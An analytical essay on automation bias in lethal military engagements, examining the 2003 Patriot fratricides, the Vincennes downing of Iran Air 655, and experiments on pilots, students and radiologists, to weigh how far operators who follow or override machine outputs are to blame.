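# Automation bias and operator fault in lethal engagements

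## What automation bias is and how it can bear on blame

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, even when contrary information is available. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, notably in aviation, where pilots use instruments that are nearly always right. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, the legal scholar Coco (2023) reports that it affects experts as well as novices wherever people have to monitor automated systems.

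Automation bias can occur even with simple software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes the British Post Office among its examples. A faulty accounting system there led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement, because the people who read its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

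Weapons operators bring the same habit to decisions about killing. Military software can pick out a radar track, a vehicle or a named person as a target, and an operator then approves the attack or lets it proceed. If the software is wrong and the operator does not catch the error, someone has to decide how far the operator is to blame. The bias complicates that judgement because it is a predictable limit of human attention that armies also try to train out of people.

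Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced vigilance in monitoring a machine because the operator assumes that it is working correctly. An air-defence operator who stops comparing the main display with a second radar after weeks of quiet watches has become complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that this happens when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An operator with automation bias, by contrast, may be monitoring closely and still side with the machine.

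Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds, and later writers have kept its terms. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation, as when a Patriot missile crew in 2003 fired on a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as a missile. The definition covers people who never check the recommendation against other information and people who have contradicting information but follow the machine anyway. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A drone operator would make one by failing to call off a strike because software meant to detect civilians near the target showed none, even though a family was visible at the edge of the video.

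People also err in the other direction. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been right.

A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each attack it proposes, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. Coco illustrates both with a drone on patrol whose software mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. In the loop, the operator receives a request to open fire and grants it. On the loop, the drone begins the attack, and the operator could override it but does not. The Patriot air-defence system can run in either mode. The Phalanx system, which protects warships from incoming fire, finds, tracks and engages targets by itself while an operator stands ready to abort. Decision-support software, which recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, keeps the human in the loop.

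The on-the-loop operator in Coco's example fits neither of Skitka's two labels well. The operator did nothing, which looks like an omission, but also went along with a wrong answer that the machine displayed. The label can affect how much people blame the operator. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research which consistently finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An army that moved its operators from in the loop to on the loop might therefore make them look less culpable, even if they saw the same information and checked it just as carefully.

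Neither arrangement guarantees that the human can intervene. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that the person may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every step, or be too slow. They add that automation bias can leave a person psychologically unable to step in.

### Where reliance ends and bias begins

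Relying on a good machine is usually sensible, and an operator who follows one into a rare mistake has not shown bias just by doing so. An invented example with round numbers helps to distinguish sensible reliance from bias.

Suppose an air-defence system follows 10,000 tracks (moving objects on radar), a tenth of them hostile. The system flags 95% of the hostile tracks and mistakenly flags 5% of the friendly ones. That makes 950 correct flags and 450 false ones, so a flagged track is 68% likely to be hostile. The figure is well below 95% because friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

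Suppose the operator has a second cue: he or she can radio the aircraft, and 80% of friendly pilots answer but only 8% of hostile ones do. A friendly pilot is therefore ten times as likely to answer as a hostile one. The cue must be independent of the flag, so that within each group, pilots answer equally often whether or not the system has flagged them.

| Tracks | Hostile | Friendly | Chance that a track is hostile |
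|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Flagged | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| Flagged, pilot answers | 76 | 360 | 17% |
| Flagged, no answer | 874 | 90 | 91% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that a track is hostile start at 1 to 9. A flag is 19 times more likely from a hostile track than from a non-hostile one (95% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. The pilot's answer divides those odds by ten, to 19 to 90, or 17%.

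The bias lies in ignoring the second cue, which is whether the pilot answers a call. An operator who has only the flag is right to think the track is probably hostile, even if the aircraft turns out to be friendly. An operator who hears the pilot answer but still treats the track as 68% likely to be hostile gives the flag more weight than the evidence warrants. So does one who has time to call and never does, since Coco's definition of the bias includes information that a proper search would have turned up. Firing on every flag would bring down 450 friendly aircraft. Holding fire whenever a pilot answers would cut that to 90 but let 76 hostile aircraft through.

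Whether to fire depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on these probabilities. If the only aim is to minimise harm, firing at a 68% chance that the aircraft is hostile makes sense unless downing a friendly aircraft is more than about twice as bad as missing a hostile one. At 17%, firing makes sense only if missing a hostile aircraft is nearly five times as bad as downing a friendly one. A crew that expects a missile to hit its ship in a minute may well think a miss is that much worse.

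Independence matters because, if the system has already taken the pilot's answer into account, discounting the flag for that answer would count it twice, and deferring to the flag would be correct. Wood and Rebera are concerned with opaque systems, whose users cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. The operator of such a system may have no way to tell whether it has already taken a cue into account.

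Researchers disagree about how to measure over-reliance, and the choice of measure affects who appears to be at fault. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, every operator who fires on one of the 450 false flags has over-relied, even those who had no other information. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that defining reliance by whether the advice was correct fails to separate different kinds of failure. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies if, when they and the machine disagree, they side with the machine more often than the rational decision-maker would.

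Comparison with a rational decision-maker is the better guide to blame because it depends on what the operator had reason to believe at the time. It also counts against an operator who ignores the pilot's answer and happens to hit a hostile aircraft, as about one in six such operators would. But it measures a rate over many decisions, which limits its use in an inquiry into a shoot-down, where there is usually only one decision to examine.

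Guo and colleagues also separate two sources of error that need different remedies. The first is a wrong idea of how often the machine is right, perhaps because nobody supplied the figures. An operator who takes "detects 95% of hostile tracks" to mean that a flagged track is 95% likely to be hostile has made this mistake, and whoever briefed the operator may have encouraged it. The second occurs when a person knows the machine's record well but still chooses badly between its answer and their own, perhaps because they lack the motivation to work through the information. That failure is harder to blame on anyone else, unless the job left no time for the work.

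### Excuse, mitigation and aggravation

An excuse is a reason why someone who did wrong is not to blame for it. Even if an operator is excused for an attack, the attack was still wrong, and the people it killed had a claim not to be attacked. Mitigation is a reason to blame or punish someone less, but not to clear them. Aggravation is a reason to judge a fault more serious.

The operator who fired after the pilot answered has an excuse if no one in that position could have taken in the answer in the seconds available. If taking it in was possible but hard, the difficulty mitigates the operator's blame. If the army had drilled the operator on exactly this conflict between flag and radio, the failure may look worse than an untrained person's would.

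Criminal law sorts faults by mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. Legal systems define the states differently, but in outline, from the gravest down, they are:

- Intent: the operator means to attack civilians.
- Knowledge: the operator is aware that the target is civilian.
- Recklessness: the operator is aware of a serious and unjustified risk that the target is civilian, and attacks anyway.
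- Negligence: the operator fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed.

Automation bias usually leads to a mistake of fact, such as taking a civilian car for a military vehicle. An operator who sincerely makes that mistake does not knowingly or intentionally attack civilians, so the dispute is mostly about recklessness and negligence, which differ in whether the operator was ever aware of the risk. An operator who fired on an aircraft without ever thinking to radio it may have been negligent, while one who heard its reply, had doubts and fired because the screen still showed "hostile" is much closer to reckless.

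"Aggravate" has three meanings here, which are easily confused. The first is to raise the level of fault, and training can do this in two ways. It changes what a reasonable person in the operator's position would notice, so that an innocent mistake becomes negligence. It is also evidence of what the operator actually knew. An operator whose instructors had demonstrated the same malfunction will find it hard to claim they were unaware of the risk, and negligence may become recklessness.

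In the second meaning, the level of fault stays the same and the moral blame grows. Two operators may both be negligent, but many people would put more blame on the one with more training, more time and a working radio, because that operator could more easily have done better.

The third meaning concerns sentencing. After a conviction, a court may treat the operator's training or position of trust as a reason for a heavier punishment within the range the law allows.

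Moral blame, criminal liability and punishment do not always correspond. Where a crime requires intent, an operator may deserve severe moral blame without having committed a crime. Lawmakers can also widen liability while keeping punishment low. Coco suggests that they consider making negligence enough for crimes committed with automated weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes to reflect the lesser blame. In a single case, automation bias can lower the operator's level of fault by preventing doubt, while training that should have kept the operator doubtful adds to the moral blame.

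### Three positions on the operator's blame

On one view, automation bias lessens blame because it is a human limit. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. If nearly anyone in the same position would have accepted the machine's answer, we can infer little about this particular operator from the error, and the operator should be blamed less, in some cases not at all.

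A second view holds that operating a weapon is a skilled job, and that resisting the machine when it is wrong is part of the skill. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note. The declaration places this duty on states and sets no rule about operators' guilt. Those who hold the second view go further and argue that an operator who has had the training and still defers to the machine has failed to do what the training was for, and is more to blame than an untrained person would be.

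The third view places much of the blame on whoever built the system or imposed it on the operator. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the bias to the user's own experience and confidence, the technical design, and the organisation's training, procedures and policies. The last two are outside the operator's control. Coco reports that the less a system leaves for the human to do, the more the human tends to trust it, and that military hierarchy may make people more reluctant to contradict a machine. On this view, a designer who reduces the system's uncertain output to a single word on a screen, or a commander who allows only a few seconds for each approval, has made the operator's error likely and should answer for a large part of it.

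## Two mistaken shoot-downs, by a Patriot battery in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait trusted their computer and shot down a British Tornado. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's own radar data fitted a civilian flight. Writers on automation bias tend to treat the two as opposites. Coco, for instance, cites the Patriot case as too much trust in a machine and the Vincennes case as too little. That is broadly right about the Patriot battery but only partly right about the Vincennes, and the difference affects what we can fairly blame an operator for.

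### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, late on 22 March 2003 by Greenwich time. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

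The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

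Patriot classifies a track partly by how it flies. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Patriot had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the aircraft, so the missing reply did not independently confirm the symbol, even though it looked like a second piece of evidence. The board concluded that the reply was missing because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

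Other checks could have exposed the error, but the battery lacked them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. With that picture, the board thought, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. (A complete power failure in the Tornado would have silenced Mode 1 as well, but the board still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.)

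The crew could still have waited, and the board found that if they had, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected both the specific threats from Iraq and how to recognize false alarms.

The crew therefore may not have shown much bias. A rational decision-maker who saw the same symbol, got no reply and had a minute to decide might well have fired too. Coco's wider definition of the bias would still apply to the crew if they had time to query the track over the radio relay, but the ministry's summary does not make clear whether a minute was enough.

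### Why the crew trusted the system

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains where the crew's trust came from. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. After the invasion of Iraq, the Army asked the laboratory to examine the human factors in the shoot-downs.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and it is much easier to misidentify a target. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised against using the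 automatic mode.

That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was very pleased with the system, and then put less experienced people on the crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect. After the 2003 shoot-downs, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

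Michael Vane, the general who asked for the laboratory's help, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to sustain vigilance under those conditions. Monitoring is tiring even when nothing happens, and long periods without an error make operators complacent. Operators who only monitor also become less aware of the situation, so they notice problems late and then have to work out what is happening before they can intervene.

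Training could have helped, but the Army's own board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official arrangement. He may be inclined to judge the Army harshly because he was ignored for years before being proved right, but the British board reached much the same view of the training.

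Hawley attributes both of the 2003 incidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, whereas the ministry describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as deciding to fire and launching the missile. In the ministry's account, the crew were in the loop and made a commission error. If the battery was in automatic mode, they were on the loop and their mistake was failing to stop a launch. They would have had the same evidence in either case.

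The British board found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but it criticised those rules as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. All the contributory factors it listed concerned equipment, procedures, training or planning. The junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that there was no single cause. Neither the ministry nor Hawley reports that the crew was punished.

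### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. Batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This precaution contributed to another shoot-down in April.

Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the false target, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

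An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to call off the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He does not record whether the Army issued the reprimand.

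The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and so gave the order without realising what they would do in response. That was not really automation bias. Leaving the missile in flight is closer to it, because by then the director had to decide whether to keep believing the track. Whether that deserved a reprimand depends on what the director could see in those seconds, and Hawley does not set out the evidence the board relied on.

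### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force shared the airfield with civilian traffic. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments on it.

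The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar, computers and displays to follow many aircraft at once. Its recordings, which survived in excellent condition, show an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, three or four miles off the centre line, and transmitted one IFF code throughout, in Mode III. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, and military aircraft can too. Aegis never recorded a reply from the airliner in Mode II, which only military aircraft use.

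Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar operators could not even tell how big a contact was, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognise types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues are therefore wrong to say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The crew supplied the labels on the screens. One operator first marked the track as unknown and assumed hostile, and another later tagged it "F-14" on the large display.

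The crew believed the airliner was an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, mainly because of one reading on a separate instrument. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. But the instrument picked up replies only from a distance that did not change as the selected aircraft moved. For about 90 seconds it kept monitoring the area around the airfield while the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying its signal to the ship.

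The crew made some checks but continued to treat the aircraft as an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late. The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports to the ship's decision-makers, challenged the aircraft again after the Mode II report and got only a Mode III response. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

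The ship also radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. The silence was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and air traffic control, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the distress channel. The ship addressed some of the warnings to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would not have known they were meant for him.

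In the last minute or so the coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Others later remembered seeing this too. The recordings contradict them:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitude a crew member later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

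Some of these memories may have formed after the event. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea. But the coordinator's reports came before the launch, and nobody fully explained them. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress settle on a story and unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought the coordinator or the people listening might have confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing.

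Rogers relied on the ship's main air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer beside him, for the air picture. The adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending as if they were fact. The large displays could not show altitude, but the small read-out on the adviser's console could, and a glance at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had worked with and thought reliable.

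### What happened to the captain and crew

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no action against anyone. Rogers had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes while directing a gun battle, and had held fire at 20 miles, where he had first meant to shoot. Fogarty thought Rogers acted prudently on the information he was given, but added that he might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's own system.

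The adviser's case divided Fogarty's superiors. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, noted that this officer had relied on one or two junior sailors "despite all of his training", although their reports must have sounded increasingly hysterical. Crist issued a non-punitive letter of censure, which would stay off the officer's record, for failing to verify the information. Crowe opposed even that, because he thought nobody could double-check every report in the heat of battle and senior officers had to rely on their teams. He also argued that publicity had made a private letter impossible. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. President Reagan agreed with the report's findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

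Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the adviser's skill made his fault worse or the pressure he was under excused it. Crist counted the adviser's training and experience against him because they made his failure to look harder to understand. Crowe judged him by what people can manage in a crowded control room with guns firing and books falling off the desks.

Crowe and Crist also disagreed about whether the false reports of descent had made any difference. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, since an aircraft could also have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more plausible, because Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and the report of a dive arrived just as Rogers was deciding whether to fire.

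Everyone who judged the crew belonged to the same chain of command, and the admiral in charge of American forces in the Gulf had agreed to the engagement beforehand. Crowe had given the public the crew's version, first describing the aircraft as diving and outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. Fogarty's report contradicted that account, which is a reason to trust its facts, but its verdict that nobody was culpable deserves more caution.

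The official verdict was that neither the operators nor Aegis was to blame, although leaks before publication had suggested a harsher conclusion and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed. Fogarty wrote that the system had worked as designed, but he also recommended changing the design to include an option to show altitude on the large display and an IFF instrument that would follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would have made the crew's mistakes less likely.

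### How the two cases differ

The Patriot crew accepted their system's wrong classification and had almost no evidence against it. The Vincennes had contradicting evidence aboard, some of it on a screen directly in front of the adviser. The adviser therefore made the worse mistake, judged by what each had reason to believe, though a better-equipped Patriot crew might still have fired, given their training.

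It is less clear that the Vincennes crew trusted their machine too little. The adviser believed colleagues without consulting the Aegis altitude reading, and nobody looked at it and decided it was wrong. The original error was partly over-reliance, because the identification supervisor took a single brief code on one instrument as proof of an F-14. This was at most a mild form of algorithm aversion, and it is more accurate to say that the crew formed a belief from one bad reading and then stopped checking it.

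The Aegis data were also inconclusive, because a hostile pilot could have climbed, flown along a civilian corridor and used Mode III. If the crew had read the displays carefully, they would have had a weaker case for firing, but not proof that the aircraft was an airliner.

The two cases also show that training can make an operator more or less to blame for an error. Operators are more at fault if they were trained to resist the error they made. Because the Army had taught the Patriot crew to make theirs, their qualifications should not count against them, and much of the blame for that shoot-down belongs to the people who set the training.

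### Would blaming deference encourage wrongful overrides?

If armies and courts punish operators for deferring to a machine, operators may protect themselves by overriding it, even when it is right. Coco similarly warns, using the Vincennes as his example, that operators whose training teaches them to "undertrust" a system may reject correct assessments and cause different accidents.

In the invented air-defence system described earlier, firing on the flag alone made sense unless downing a friendly aircraft was more than about twice as bad as missing a hostile one. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will instead compare the blame for each error. If the army attaches three times as much blame to downing a friendly aircraft as to missing a hostile one, this operator will stop firing on flags, and all 950 hostile aircraft that the system flagged will get through.

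The Vincennes case is weak evidence for this worry. Nobody aboard had been threatened with punishment for trusting Aegis, and nobody overrode a recommendation from it. If fear of blame affected the crew, it probably did so through the memory of USS Stark, an American frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had attacked by mistake the year before. After that attack, the Navy stressed to commanders that they need not wait to be shot at. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision. This suggests that reacting to one kind of error can help cause the opposite error, but the pressure was towards firing and had little to do with trust in machines.

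The aftermath of the Patriot shoot-downs supports the objection better. Putting the launchers on standby was meant to restrain the system, but it contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. He also warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. These were policy changes, not the choices of frightened operators, but they show how easily an organisation can overcorrect.

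The usual reply is that operators should have calibrated trust in the machine, meaning trust that matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Coco answers the worry about undertrust along these lines, arguing that proper training in recognising a machine's errors can reduce both kinds of mistake if better design and organisation support it. On this view, operators are at fault when they ignore available evidence, whichever way it points. The Vincennes adviser would be open to blame for not looking at the altitude, and so would a Patriot operator who received a friendly IFF reply and fired anyway. An operator who overrode a machine out of reflexive distrust, with no good reason, would also be at fault.

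The same invented example supports the reply. Suppose the operator also radios each flagged aircraft. If nobody answers, the odds that the aircraft is hostile rise to nearly 10 to 1, and the operator fires even if downing a friendly aircraft brings three times as much blame as sparing a hostile one. If the pilot answers, the odds fall to about 1 in 5, and the operator holds fire whether or not the two mistakes bring equal blame. Blaming operators for failing to check therefore distorts their decisions much less than blaming them for every friendly aircraft they hit.

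That works only if there is time for the check and someone can later establish whether the operator made it. The Vincennes inquiry could reconstruct what many of the operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and the air-warfare adviser did at theirs, because investigators could not extract the data from that part of the system. The finding that the adviser never looked at the altitude rests largely on his own testimony. Operators have a reason to be less candid if such testimony can expose them to blame.

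To calibrate their trust, operators also need experience of the machine being wrong, which most rarely get. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion, including the two attacks on friendly aircraft. A crew told to trust the system without question could not have guessed that the error rate was so high. Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually, on hard cases that show where the system fails. After 2003 the Army added incidents like these to its training and taught crews how to query a classification. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for this job. An army that has not given its operators experience of the system's failures has weak grounds for blaming them when they trust it too much.

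## Experiments on pilots and students on resisting the bias

Psychologists have run experiments in which a machine that is usually right gives a wrong answer that its users have the means to notice. The early experiments used flight simulations, not weapons, but they are still the main evidence on whether an operator who accepts a wrong answer could have done better.

### Pilots and a false fire alert

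In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though they had been reminded of five other indicators of fire.

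This result may overstate the bias. An airliner can fly with one engine off, but a fire can bring it down, so a pilot with no time to look further might sensibly shut the engine down even if the alert was quite likely to be false. The pilots' fault, if any, was not checking the other indicators first, which should have taken only a few seconds.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Mosier's group in which one engine was on fire and an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the other. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist. Shutting down the healthy engine is hard to defend as caution, and the difference between the groups suggests that the automation accounted for much of the error.

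### Students with and without an aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, describes an experiment with 80 students that Skitka also covers in her report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do.

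The eight sessions lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who looked at the right part of the screen could catch every error.

Students with the aid made more omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Still, they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. An army could therefore have good reason to introduce such an aid even knowing it would cause some new mistakes.

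On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Guo and colleagues' distinction between misjudging a machine and using it badly is helpful here, because these students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five and still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. Better information about its error rate would probably not have helped them much.

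Skitka and colleagues then tested several remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
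|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about the errors made a statistically reliable difference. It cut commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. The "Verify" prompt had no effect, and neither did adding a second person, although that person also had multiplication problems to work through and so was not a dedicated checker.

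Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. But teaching can reduce it. In Skitka's experiment, a few minutes of teaching considerably reduced one kind of error, although the students still followed more than two in six of the wrong instructions. This result can be used to excuse operators, because errors remained, or to hold them responsible, because teaching helped.

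### Which of these findings still hold

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants. The main result, that wrong advice makes many people, including experts, perform much worse, still holds with newer AI systems. In one of the clearest examples, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI.

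| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the AI was right | Correct readings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experts are vulnerable too, as older work claimed, but the most experienced radiologists resisted the bias more than twice as often as the least experienced. Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly found that false alarms from an AI affected radiologists looking for aneurysms, but that the most experienced remained the most accurate. Romeo and Conti regard professional experience as the most important protection against the bias. However, Dratsch's experienced radiologists made fewer commission errors than the others but about as many omission errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 simulator study were more prone to omission errors.

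Workload also still matters, though researchers now explain its role differently. They once thought the bias arose mainly when people did several tasks at once. Later reviewers also found it in people doing a single task, and concluded that the difficulty of checking the machine's answer matters more. The finding on reliability has held up better. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more of these errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that applies to weapons, improving a system will reduce its mistakes but leave operators less likely to catch those that remain.

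Newer findings on warnings are more encouraging than those in the 2010 review. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants with an AI's help and found that those who learned of its possible errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Subject knowledge helps too. Nurses and doctors with training in wound care were less likely to accept an AI's wrong assessment of a wound, and Kahn and colleagues found military cadets less prone to the bias than the public. But feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not help in a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft.

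Some researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people making employment decisions followed an algorithm's advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, and two other teams also found that people mainly accepted advice that confirmed their existing views. When blame is assigned, an operator who approves a strike because the software agrees with a prejudice about the people in the picture deserves less sympathy than one whom the software misled.

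Romeo and Conti left out unpublished work and conference papers, which may have made the bias look more consistent than it is. They also treated bias and complacency as one phenomenon. Eleven of their 35 studies come from healthcare and only five from national security, so the figures for radiologists are at best a rough guide to how air-defence crews behave.

### The argument for excusing the operator

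Someone who thinks that these findings excuse the operator could argue as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a wrongful act only if he or she had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. Automation bias affects most people, is partly unconscious and persists after warnings.
3. An operator under its influence therefore had no fair opportunity to notice the machine's error.
4. So the operator is not to blame for acting on that error.

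The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known defence of the opening premise in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He thought it fair to punish only people who had the normal physical and mental capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

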